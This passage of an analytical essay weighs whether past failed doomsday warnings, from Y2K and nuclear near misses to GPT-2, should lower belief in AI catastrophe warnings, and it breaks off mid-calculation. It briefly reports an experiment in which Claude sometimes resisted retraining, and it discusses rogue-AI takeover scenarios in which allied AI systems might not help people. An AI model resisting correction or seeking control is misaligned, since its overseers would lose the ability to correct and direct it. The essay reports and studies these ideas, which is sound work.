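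Both sides can be partly right. Banks and telephone companies probably did need the repairs, but fixing minor systems only after they failed would have saved a good deal of money. The predictions of collapse look poor either way, because the repairs were well advanced by 1999 and the forecasters could have known it. According to a column in ITWeb, talk of a "computer-induced apocalypse" arguably made a repairable engineering problem seem beyond human control.

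### Nuclear war

In December 1960, the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow told American scientists it was certain that, if the arms race continued, some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years through accident, folly or madness. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so Snow was badly overconfident. But unlike the Kuwait smoke, the danger he described remains. Nine countries have about 12,000 warheads between them, and errors or misunderstandings have brought their use closer several times.

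| Date | What went wrong | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| October 1962 | American ships dropped practice depth charges to force up a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo | By some accounts the captain wanted to fire, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, dissuaded him |
| November 1979 | A training scenario in American warning computers looked like a full Soviet attack | Radars and satellites showed no missiles |
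| June 1980 | A faulty chip made American screens show thousands of incoming missiles | The numbers made no sense, and other sensors showed nothing |
| September 1983 | A Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm |
| January 1995 | Russian radar crews feared that a Norwegian research rocket was a missile | Officers tracked it until it was clearly heading away from Russia |

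Historians disagree about how close these incidents came to war. The account of the submarine incident relies largely on what a few men remembered decades later, and Petrov's superiors would have wanted confirmation from other radars before acting. A safeguard also worked in each incident, though sometimes that safeguard was one person's judgement, which planners had not intended to rely on. The failure of Snow's prediction is good evidence that nuclear war was less likely than he thought in the 1960s, but much weaker evidence that it is unlikely now.

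### Fears that physicists checked

Scientists have ruled out some possible catastrophes by calculation before anyone predicted them. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic explosion could make nitrogen in the air undergo fusion and ignite the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the burning air would radiate heat away faster than fusion could produce it, so the reaction would die out.

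Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started up in 2008, two men sued in Hawaii to stop it, arguing that it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, had already pointed out that cosmic rays hit the Earth with more energy than the collider's beams, and that over billions of years they have produced the equivalent of its entire programme at least a hundred thousand times without harm.

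This reply has a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes. If such black holes were stable and dangerous, they would have destroyed many of these stars long ago, but astronomers can see plenty of very old ones.

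The fear of **self-replicating nanomachines** has been answered less completely. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described microscopic machines that could copy themselves from ordinary matter and, if they got loose, turn the living world to dust within days, a scenario known as "grey goo". Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, calculated in 2000 that machines working that fast would give off a lot of heat. Machines slow enough to warm the planet by no more than about 4°C would take around 20 months to consume the living world, which would give people time to notice and respond. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that factories built on nanotechnology wouldn't need machines that copy themselves in the wild. These arguments make an accident unlikely, but they don't prove that nobody could build such machines on purpose. The fear has faded mainly because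 nobody knows how to build them.

Calculations can also go wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to have the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react, but it did, and the force reached 15 million tonnes. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The cosmic-ray argument is safer than the bomb calculation because it relies on what has already happened to real stars and planets, and much less on a model of something new.

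### Warnings that came true

In 2007, virologists in Hong Kong called the coronaviruses in horseshoe bats, together with the trade in wild mammals for food in southern China, a "time bomb". Bill Gates said in a 2015 talk that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus. In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned of a real threat that a fast-moving respiratory disease would kill 50 to 80 million people. The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 and the disruption it caused killed about 15 million people in 2020 and 2021.

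These warnings had some effect, since many governments had pandemic plans. But most of the plans were for influenza, and stocks of masks and ventilators ran short within weeks.

Public health officials had also raised false alarms. After a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of swine flu in 1976, the US health secretary wrote that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. The epidemic never came, but the government vaccinated about 45 million people, and about 450 of them developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a kind of paralysis. People who judged pandemic experts only by this false alarm would have ignored them in 2019. The experts' record in 2019 is also misleading on its own, because their warnings in 1976 had sounded almost as urgent.

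### What a fair sample would look like

Famous warnings, like famous forecasts of AGI, are a biased sample, and some of the scares people cite never happened. At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had at some point considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Victorian doctors did worry that jolting trains could drive passengers mad, and accidents with overhead wires frightened New Yorkers in the 1880s, but it is hard to find anyone credible who thought either technology would end the world.

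To get a fair sample, researchers would have to collect warnings without knowing how they turned out. They could take every warning of mass death in a few scientific journals and government assessments between, say, 1950 and 2000. For each one, they would record the predicted harm, deadline, stated probability and any conditions before anyone looked up the outcome. Someone else would then record what happened and whether people had done anything to prevent the harm. The researchers would also need to check which actual disasters had been predicted, since a list of warnings leaves out disasters that came without one.

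Anyone grading past predictions would also have to decide what counts as coming true. The blogger algon33 points out that many of the warnings people laugh at were partly right, since machines did put textile workers out of work and books did make people worse at memorising epic poems. Some of his other examples are a stretch, and he agrees that the benefits were usually greater. But a grader who asks only whether civilisation survived will count every correct warning of a smaller harm as a false alarm.

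The British government's National Risk Register shows how hard it can be to grade a prediction. The 2017 edition allowed for up to 750,000 deaths in an influenza pandemic but only about 100 from a new infectious disease. Covid, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. The register was right that a pandemic was among the worst things that could happen to the country but wrong about which kind, so its grade depends on whether it is judged on the risk of any pandemic or on which virus would cause one.

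### GPT-2 and the charge of crying wolf

Nobody has collected warnings about AI in this way, but critics often say that AI safety advocates have already raised false alarms. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said at the same 2024 conference that people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world".

GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text for several plausible paragraphs, is usually the first example given of a failed prediction of catastrophe. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced that the company would release only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications". It listed misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or fake social media posts, and spam and phishing. It didn't mention mass death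 or loss of control, and it didn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release". The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an article from the time that urged the company to release the model, attributes that phrase to the flurry of media coverage.

OpenAI also called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't sure the decision was right, and expected that other researchers could reproduce the model. It then released larger versions in stages, and on 5 November Synced (2019) reported the release of the full model.

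OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* says that over those nine months the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next largest version, which was already public. Other researchers had trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, so misuse was possible, but nobody seemed to be attempting it. OpenAI thought misuse would become more likely if such programs became more reliable.

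OpenAI had therefore overestimated the harm that GPT-2 itself would do, at least in its first months, but it was right about the kind of harm. Since 2024 it has regularly reported shutting down accounts that used its later models for scams and covert propaganda. GPT-2 is a fair example of excessive caution about spam, but it isn't evidence of how accurate predictions of catastrophe are, because OpenAI hadn't made one.

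The comparison with GPT-2 came up again in April 2026, when Anthropic declined to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Dario Amodei had been one of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* noted that far more powerful models had appeared since GPT-2 "without unleashing Armageddon", but concluded that Amodei might be right this time.

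There was better evidence for this warning than for the one about GPT-2. Anthropic said Mythos had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and the makers of that software could check the claim. Apple, the Linux Foundation and Google, a direct competitor, joined the project to use the model for defence. Anthropic also stood to gain. It planned to charge participants five times the price of its previous model once they had used up $100 million of free access, and Mint's *The Frankenstein problem is old hat* adds that the announcement brought publicity it couldn't have bought. The columnist still thinks Amodei was probably sincere, because holding back a product costs revenue. The warning was about hacking, so it would be a mistake, as it was with GPT-2, to call it a failed prophecy of doom because the world hasn't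 ended.

### Dated warnings about AI

None of the best-known public appeals gave a date for disaster. The open letter of March 2023 asked companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and the one-sentence statement that May compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in Time that spring predicted that everyone would die if anyone built a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, but it didn't predict when. Companies have since trained much stronger systems than GPT-4 without a catastrophe. This counts slightly against the concerns of those who signed the pause letter, but a person who wants a pause because of a 5% risk expects no catastrophe 19 times out of 20.

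Elon Musk came closest to making a dated prediction that failed. In a November 2014 comment on the website Edge, he put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most (Benson, 2014, *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us*). He said he didn't mean narrow AI and that this was "not a case of crying wolf". According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, the comment soon disappeared, and his spokespeople said it was authentic but that he had meant it as a private email. The ten years ran out in November 2024. By then people had used chatbots to cheat and defraud one another, but nothing had happened that fits the natural meaning of his words. A defender could say that Musk predicted a risk and not an event, but then almost no outcome could have shown him to be wrong.

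Musk's critics weren't always more accurate than he was. After Musk repeated his warning about AI to American state governors in 2017, the philosopher Don Howard compared him to Chicken Little, the fable character who thinks the sky is falling. Howard argued in part that no one was trying to build a general AI, because the market wanted specialised systems. But DeepMind and OpenAI had already announced that they aimed to build one.

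Yudkowsky's clearest failed prediction was about nanotechnology. In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about 20, he guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought its deliberate misuse was virtually certain unless superintelligence came first. Ben Garfinkel quotes this prediction in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, but admits that he picked his examples because they were bad and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Yudkowsky has also disowned everything he wrote before 2003. But like his current forecast, the old one predicted near-certain doom from a technology that was about to arrive, so it is reasonable to hold it against his confidence. It is much less relevant to Hinton or Christiano, who reached their views separately and give far lower probabilities.

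The warnings of 2023 were more careful than the headlines about them. That June, The Independent's *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser* reported an interview with Matt Clifford, who advised the British prime minister on AI. Clifford had said that cyber or biological weapons "could kill many humans", given how good he expected models to be in two years. He protested that the headlines didn't reflect his views, according to IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*. He did exaggerate elsewhere in the interview, when he said that people could already use AI to create new recipes for biological weapons.

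Anthropic's account of the same abilities a month later was more modest. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate subcommittee that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". He saw a substantial risk that AI systems would be able to fill in all the missing steps in two to three years, unless companies added safeguards. That period ended in July 2026 without any known large-scale biological attack, but Amodei hadn't predicted one, and the main AI companies did add safeguards. His claim could fail only if models without safeguards couldn't supply those steps. OpenAI rated its models' risk in this area as "high" in 2025, which is weak evidence that his timing was roughly right.

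Some advocates went further. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict controls on models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations, which it thought could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that threshold, Llama 2, for anyone to download. In late 2024, after researchers showed in a contrived experiment that Claude would sometimes resist retraining, a popular anonymous account on X presented the result as a sign that its readers might soon be dead. One of the researchers publicly wished that the account would stop doing this.

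So prominent researchers and companies have mostly not cried wolf, but Musk and some campaigners have. Such warnings will be easier to judge in a few years because some people now give dates. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports Amodei's warning that a "swarm" of AI-driven machines could take over the internet in less than a year, or by about autumn 2027. Jacob Coxon's warning runs to the end of the decade. Gates, who was right about the virus, gave no date. He told NBC that AI is "certainly" powerful enough to cause an event that kills a billion people, according to Cho's *AI’s dangerous rush is already raising alarms*. Because he was describing what AI can do now, we can check his claim only by asking how such an event would happen.

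## How much should past failures lower belief in a new warning?

The argument from failed predictions holds even if the old warnings were reasonable. Intelligent and sincere people have often built plausible arguments that disaster was near. Many of their listeners couldn't find the mistake, and the disaster still didn't happen. So if an argument for doom is hard to refute, that is poor evidence that it is true. A person who can't say what is wrong with the case for AI catastrophe may still reasonably doubt it.

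The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested why such arguments might persuade people more than they should. He argues that because destroying things is easier than creating them, it is easier to describe how the world might end than how a changed world would function. He also thinks people get gloomier the longer they reason about an unfamiliar future. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replies to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that being unable to predict the future is no reason to expect it to be fine. That is true, but it doesn't answer Cowen's point about persuasion. If people can tell a convincing story of ruin about almost any powerful technology, a convincing story about AI is weak evidence that AI will cause ruin.

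Some AI safety campaigners accept that past failed warnings are some evidence against a new one. *Memetic Judo #1*, a LessWrong post that offers replies to this argument, calls it valid but weak, a rule of thumb for people who haven't yet looked at the evidence about AI. The post also borrows an opposing induction from Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur, who argues that the most destructive technology available has become steadily more powerful, from clubs to gunpowder to nuclear arsenals, so eventually one will be able to destroy everything. But the trend hasn't been that steady, since the world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and is now less than a fifth of that.

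### The coffeepocalypse

A cruder version of the sceptics' argument is common online. According to *The doomers were right*, Yann LeCun has compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee, and the writer Daniel Jeffries has defended this kind of comparison. In a 2024 essay about what he called the "coffeepocalypse", Alexander tried to find a form of the argument that works.

The fact that people once worried needlessly about coffee shows that some warnings are false, which nobody denies, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is safe. Alexander wrote that one could just as well argue that because somebody once wrongly believed that halibut aren't fish, AI must be a fish. He then noticed the same mistake on his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of nuclear power less than a day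 before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Alexander had enjoyed this story as a lesson in humility, but Rutherford's mistake doesn't show that superintelligence is possible.

Perhaps people mention coffee to remind listeners of many other panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But people also took many dangers too lightly, including tobacco and leaded petrol. Anyone who relies on the panics has to show that they are more common than the neglected dangers, and Alexander thinks nobody has done so. He also considered treating coffee as one case from a large sample. If someone had picked it at random from all past fears, it would be slight evidence that fears are usually groundless. But anyone who looks for a false alarm will always find one, so an example found that way is almost no evidence.

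Coffee isn't a good example of a failed warning. Charles II tried to close England's coffeehouses in 1675 because he thought people were plotting in them, and in July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called Parisians to arms outside a café, two days before they stormed the Bastille.

Alexander never found a version of the argument that satisfied him, but some of his readers came closer. One suggested that people who bring up coffee are applying a rule that most threats come to nothing if the people promoting them gain from being believed. This rule is sensible for judging warnings from AI companies, but much less useful for judging warnings from retired academics or people who resign from those companies in protest.

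Another reader discussed the old complaint that young people are getting worse. If older people have always said this, however the young behaved, then hearing it again is no evidence about how they behave now. Likewise, if people respond to every new technology with the same alarm, their alarm about AI is no evidence that AI is dangerous. This version of the argument is valid, but its premise is doubtful, because few experts on trains or electricity expected them to kill everyone.

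In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, Collins and Collins compare accurate predictions of doom with inaccurate ones and stress that legitimate concerns come with actionable solutions. The ozone warning fits this pattern, since governments could ban the gases responsible. But the 1976 swine flu scare also came with a solution, a vaccine, and was still a false alarm. A solution makes a warning more useful, but it isn't a reliable sign that the danger is real.

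A critic on LessWrong put the sceptical case better than most sceptics do, arguing that people overestimate the threat from new things, even though technology sometimes does harm. Only an unbiased sample of warnings could test that claim.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, examined 88 cases that people had cited as regulation of minor or nonexistent risks. They accepted only four, including the swine flu scare. The others included real risks, risks that scientists were still arguing about, and scares that had never led to any regulation. This suggests that people who compile lists of false alarms don't check them very carefully. But four in 88 isn't the rate of false warnings, because a scare that never led to regulation could still have been false.

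The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* has the opposite bias, toward warnings that proved correct, as its title suggests. Hansen and Tickner report in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that most of its cases were real dangers that authorities had been warned about and ignored.

### Which past cases count?

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a simple way to turn a reference class into a probability. It assumes a uniform prior, which means that before looking at any cases, one treats every possible rate of true warnings, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. If *s* out of *n* past warnings came true, then:

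> chance that the next warning is true = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

If none of 30 warnings came true, the chance that the next one will is 1/32, or about 3%. If five of them did, it is 6/32, or about 19%. The same formula gives very different answers for other classes. In the table, the warning counts are invented to show the arithmetic, and the counts of inventions and species are rough figures from *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*.

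| Reference class | Came true | Chance for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Major inventions killing all of humanity | 0 in 100 | 1% |
| Predictions of human extinction | 0 in 30 | 3% |
| Warnings by a technology's own experts | 5 in 30 | 19% |
| More intelligent species replacing their predecessors | 12 in 12 | 93% |

Alexander uses the inventions and the species to show how easily either side can find a reference class that supports it. People on LessWrong call this "reference class tennis", and he agrees with them that it is better to avoid it. Base rates can't settle the question unless someone gives a reason for choosing one class over another. There are such reasons, and they count against some of these classes more than others.

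Sceptics usually have in mind the class of extinction predictions. Most of these came from religious prophets, who erred in a different way from people who reason about machines. Suppose a historian finds 270 more failed prophecies in old sermons. The formula would then give 1/302, or 0.3%, but finding those sermons shouldn't make us estimate the risk from AI as ten times lower. The class is also a poor guide to an event that kills one person in ten, because such events have happened. The Black Death probably killed more than a tenth of humanity.

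Warnings from a technology's own experts are closer to the AI case, but they are hard to grade. In a passage of *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo lists four predictions of doom that had wide expert support. He considers the fear of overpopulation false, but ozone loss, climate change and nuclear war real dangers that people have so far averted or reduced. If those three warnings count as true, the formula gives a 67% chance that the next one is true. If a warning counts as true only when the catastrophe happens, none of the four was true, and the formula gives 17%. Petillo was working from memory, and adding two expert warnings he left out, about Kuwait's burning oil wells and the 1976 swine flu, lowers the figures to 50% and 12.5%. He also exaggerates when he calls the real dangers threats to human existence, since ozone loss was never likely to kill everyone.

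With so few cases, the result mostly reflects the uniform prior. With no cases, the formula gives 50%, which is also the probability Alexander recommends for a statement one knows nothing about. But 50% can't be right for every prediction at once. AI can't have a 50% chance each of killing everyone, making everyone immortal and changing very little.

The record of species is much less clear than 12 out of 12. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* coexisted in the same part of Kenya for several hundred thousand years. Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans arrived, but the two interbred, and most people alive today have some Neanderthal ancestry. The 100% rate is partly due to word choice, because people seldom call a species a "successor" while the earlier one is still thriving.

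Encounters between human societies had more varied results. After 1492, the population of the Americas fell by perhaps 80–90%, largely because of diseases from Europe. British rule in India brought terrible famines but no comparable collapse, and Japan avoided conquest. All these comparisons assume that AI has become more capable than people and competes with them for something. They may help show how badly that would go, but they aren't evidence that it will happen within five years.

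The cases in a good reference class share whatever would cause the harm, not just alarming language. People who think AI will remain a tool should compare it with other inventions, while those who expect it to pursue its own goals have more reason to look at species and empires. They disagree about the class because they disagree about what AI is, and evidence about AI systems can help settle that.

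A reader who can't decide which class to use can give each one a weight. Suppose the question is what would happen if people built machines more intelligent than themselves, and the reader puts 50% on predictions of extinction, 40% on expert warnings and 10% on species. The weighted average is about 18%, and half of it comes from the 10% weight on species. If the reader cuts that weight to 1% and moves the other 9 points to predictions of extinction, the average falls to about 10%. The answer depends more on whether AI resembles a new species than on how many past predictions of extinction were wrong.

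The base rate for warnings is calculated from cases where somebody gave a warning, so a reader who starts from 3% shouldn't raise it just because Geoffrey Hinton is worried. Other evidence can still raise it. For example, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 5 would raise it from 3% to about 13%.

### People who always warn

A poor record is a reason to ignore a person's warnings, but not a reason to think there is no danger. A campaigner who predicts catastrophe from every new technology would warn about AI whether or not it was dangerous, so the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1. A listener who gave AI catastrophe a 5% chance before the warning should still give it 5% afterwards. Even a drop to 4% would make sense only if the campaigner were more likely to warn about a technology if it was safe than if it was dangerous.

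The villagers in Aesop's fable were right to stop listening to the boy who cried wolf. But his false alarms didn't change the number of wolves in the hills, so the villagers should have kept checking the sheep as often as if he had never shouted.

Most people who warn are more selective than that. If someone warns about 90% of dangerous technologies and 60% of safe ones, their warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise a 5% estimate to about 7%. If they warn about 80% of dangerous technologies and only 5% of safe ones, the ratio is 16, which would raise the same 5% estimate to 46%.

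A list of false alarms isn't enough to work out these ratios. About seven in ten American tornado warnings are false alarms, but people are still wise to take shelter, because a 30% chance of a tornado is far higher than the chance on an ordinary afternoon. We also need to know how often a person could have warned and didn't. Thirty false alarms are a much worse record for someone who has looked at 31 technologies than for someone who has looked at 3,000. Hinton and fellow neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio worked in the field for decades before they began to warn prominently, in 2023, that AI might threaten humanity, so neither is a habitual warner.

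Fortune (2026) points out that people more senior than Jacob Coxon had said much the same as he did at least four times since 2023. Repetition alone doesn't make a warning stronger or weaker, though a warning does get weaker if the people repeating it gave a date that has passed.

Alexander compares this with testing a new drug. A cautious friend warns that 100 milligrams might be dangerous, then 250, then 500, but each dose is harmless. The person taking the drug concludes that the friend is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is safe at any dose, and a 5% chance that the danger begins at each of ten steps. After three safe steps, the chance that the drug is safe at any dose has risen to 59%, but the chance that the next step is deadly has also risen, from 5% to 6%. The harmless release of a model such as GPT-4 can likewise make AI in general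 look safer without making the next, more powerful model any safer.

Someone who always says there is no danger is as uninformative as someone who always warns of it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Rock is Strong* describes a security guard in a shop that might be robbed once every decade or two. The noises he hears are nearly always the wind, so he is tempted to stop checking. If he hears one noise a night and always blames the wind, he will be right more than 99.9% of the time, but he would say the same if there were a burglar in the building. People who dismiss every prediction of human extinction have an even better record, because nobody would survive to point out that they were wrong.

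### Nobody records an extinction

Nobody can find a past prediction of human extinction that came true, because nobody would be left to find it. This is an observation selection effect, in which the evidence people can find depends on their being there to find it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this effect leads people to underestimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could discover in their own past.

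Their main example assumes a 50% chance of a huge volcanic eruption in a given period, and a 10% chance that people survive one. Imagine 100 such planets. Fifty have no eruption. The other 50 have one, and people survive on only five of those. That leaves 55 planets with people on them, and only five of these, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high as the survivors' histories suggest.

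Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but argues that it applies to a different question. The arithmetic gives what survivors will see, given the true rate of eruptions. Survivors have to infer the true rate from what they see, and their own survival is evidence that eruptions are rare.

To check this with numbers, suppose people have survived 11 periods, one of which had an eruption, and want to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 50% or one in 11.

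| Evidence | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|
| People survived all 11 periods | One in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| The survivors' record contains one eruption | 50%, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | One in 11, by 72 to 1 |

The anthropic shadow appears in the second row, where the record favours the higher rate. But survival is much stronger evidence for the lower rate, and the two combined favour the lower rate by exactly as much as they would if eruptions were harmless. Thomas concludes that the two effects cancel out in general, so the rate people observe over a long enough record is a good estimate of the true rate.

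How long life has lasted is evidence about how often events that could end it happen, because the first depends a lot on the second. The opposite view can seem right because of cases like fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, where catching only large fish doesn't show how many small ones are in the pond. But the size of the holes normally has nothing to do with which fish live there.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have found a dead planet, so she can clearly count life's long survival on Earth as evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that a human with the same geological records has the same evidence, even though the human couldn't have found a dead planet.

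A defender of the anthropic shadow could reply that a large enough universe will have survivors on some planets however high the risk, and only survivors can ask the question, so people shouldn't count their own survival as evidence that the risk is low. Thomas admits that his answer depends on disputed choices about how people should reason from their own existence. He prefers the ordinary rule of matching one's beliefs to known chances, which people apply to coins without asking how many observers each toss might create. That seems safer, since the alternative would complicate much ordinary reasoning about chance.

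This dispute matters less for AI than one might expect. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. On Thomas's analysis, that survival favours an annual natural extinction risk of one in 100 million over an annual risk of one in 14,000 by about a million to one. But there were no advanced AI systems for almost all of that time, so humanity's survival is very weak evidence that they are safe, with or without an anthropic shadow.

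The shadow also can't hide a disaster that leaves survivors. If AI had killed a tenth of humanity, billions of people would remember it, just as survivors of the Black Death left many accounts of the plague. The absence of any such disaster is therefore evidence against the proponents' view, and they can't attribute it to selection. If they argue that an AI takeover would come suddenly, without smaller disasters first, then the absence of smaller disasters counts for little against them, but they also can't treat every minor accident as a sign that a takeover is coming.

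Near misses are also usable evidence, but surviving them proves less than people often assume. If each of the five nuclear incidents between 1962 and 1995 had an independent 50% chance of starting a war, there was only a 3% chance of getting through all five without one. If the chance was 2% each time, the figure rises to 90%, and at 0.1% it is 99.5%. The absence of war is therefore strong evidence against 50%, but it barely helps to choose between 2% and 0.1%, even though the first risk is twenty times the second. To tell those two apart, investigators have to work out which safeguard stopped each incident and which others would have remained if it had failed.

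## Must a warning name a concrete route to harm?

Sceptics who accept that AI may soon outperform people often ask exactly how it would kill anyone. Gary Marcus says he has never seen a proponent explain this well, and Michael Vermeer objects that predictions of extinction depend on steps nobody can test. The question is fair, but a warning can be right even if the person giving it has no good answer. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, made the staff of a maternity ward wash their hands in chlorinated lime before examining patients. About 18% of the mothers had died in April, and about 2% died in June. Semmelweis knew nothing about bacteria and blamed particles from corpses. Many colleagues rejected his advice, partly because he had no convincing theory.

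He did have the ward's death records, which were better evidence than a theory. Proponents have no record of AI catastrophes, so they need a mechanism more than he did.

### What a good answer adds

A warning that names a concrete route to harm may still be wrong, but other people can check it. Molina and Rowland said that sunlight would break up CFCs in the stratosphere and that the freed chlorine would destroy ozone, so other scientists could look for the chlorine. Within weeks of the fires in Kuwait, observers could see that the smoke wasn't rising as Carl Sagan had predicted.

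A route also shows which barriers matter most. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the method to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which broke a meltdown into smaller failures and gave each a probability. The study found that small leaks and operators' mistakes contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe break that most safety planning focused on. Four years later, a stuck valve and a series of mistakes caused about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island to melt. The EU's code of practice now calls for developers of the most powerful AI models to do this kind of modelling with "state of the art" methods, which it doesn't define.

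Asking for a route also brings out unstated assumptions. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. About three-quarters of the conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. Speakers stated more than 90% of their factual premises but left out about a third of their causal premises, or claims about what would lead to what. The language models had to guess the unstated premises, although two people checked a sample. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. Speakers nearly always stated their forecasts, so asking for a route helps most with the causal premises.

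### The chess reply

After a talk in 2023, the host asked Eliezer Yudkowsky to describe one or two ways that AI might destroy humanity. He replied that nobody can predict exactly where a smarter chess program will move. He and Nate Soares make this argument in *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person would have to play as well as Stockfish, a leading chess program, to predict its every move, but anyone can predict that it will win. They think people likewise can't predict each action a superintelligence would take in pursuing a goal in the real world, but can predict that it would achieve the goal.

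They are right about chess. Windows on Theory, a blog, notes that even the best human players can't compete meaningfully with software on an ordinary laptop. Players can work out their chances from the two sides' ratings:

> expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(rating gap ÷ 400))

An amateur rated 1,100 who plays Stockfish 14, rated about 3,550, should expect to score about one point in every 1.3 million games. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, a LessWrong post, points out that Stockfish can beat any human even though it still misjudges some drawn positions.

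We can be this confident without knowing the moves because people and programs have played millions of rated games. The record of those games is evidence in the same way that Semmelweis's death records were. We have no such record of people and smarter machines competing for control of the world, so the prediction about AI depends on how similar that contest would be to the games.

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* lists several differences between chess and a conflict with a rogue AI. Chess players see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead, and both sides start with the same pieces. A rogue AI would start with far less than governments and large companies have. It would also have to deal with systems, such as living organisms and elections, that may be too complicated for anyone to predict without slow experiments.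 Intelligence matters less in some contests than in others, and in noughts and crosses even a perfect player can only draw against a careful opponent.

An amateur chess player of about 1,100 strength tested how much a material advantage matters by playing Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. Stockfish lost nine games out of ten without its queen, but when it was missing only a rook, it played about 50 games before losing one. Stockfish's developers didn't design it for such games, though. Programmers have since trained another engine, Leela, to play without its queen, and it beats many strong amateurs in fast games. A large enough material advantage can still make up for a huge difference in skill, but an experiment with one engine may badly underestimate how large it has to be. The amateur also knew from the first move that they were playing a game, whereas people might not realize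 they were in a contest with AI until they had lost much of their advantage.

Understanding AI adds that a person can get an even chance against a chess program by running a second copy and playing its recommended moves. People could likewise ask other AI systems for help against a rogue one. This works in chess because the second copy plays to win for whichever side it is given. If several companies trained their systems in similar ways and the systems ended up with similar goals, the ones people asked might not help. The chess example doesn't show how likely that is, because it depends on how AI systems behave.

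The chess analogy shows that we shouldn't expect to win just because we can't think of how we would lose. It doesn't give a probability of losing, and it is little help in estimating how many people would die. The loser of a chess game often has most of their pieces left, and people could lose control of the world without a tenth of them dying. In *Resources for Chapter 6*, Yudkowsky and Soares go beyond the analogy and consider technologies that an advanced AI might realistically develop.

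### Long chains of conditions

In 2014 the engineer Alan Winfield listed five things that would have to happen before AI became a serious problem. People would have to build human-level AI, and the AI would have to fully understand how it works and use that understanding to become superintelligent. It would then have to start consuming resources, by accident or out of malice, and people would have to fail to switch it off. Winfield thought the combination improbable but not impossible. In the Scientific American article *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, Michael Shermer, publisher of Skeptic magazine, quotes the list as his first reason for doubt.

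Winfield gave no probabilities. If each condition has a 60% chance and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is:

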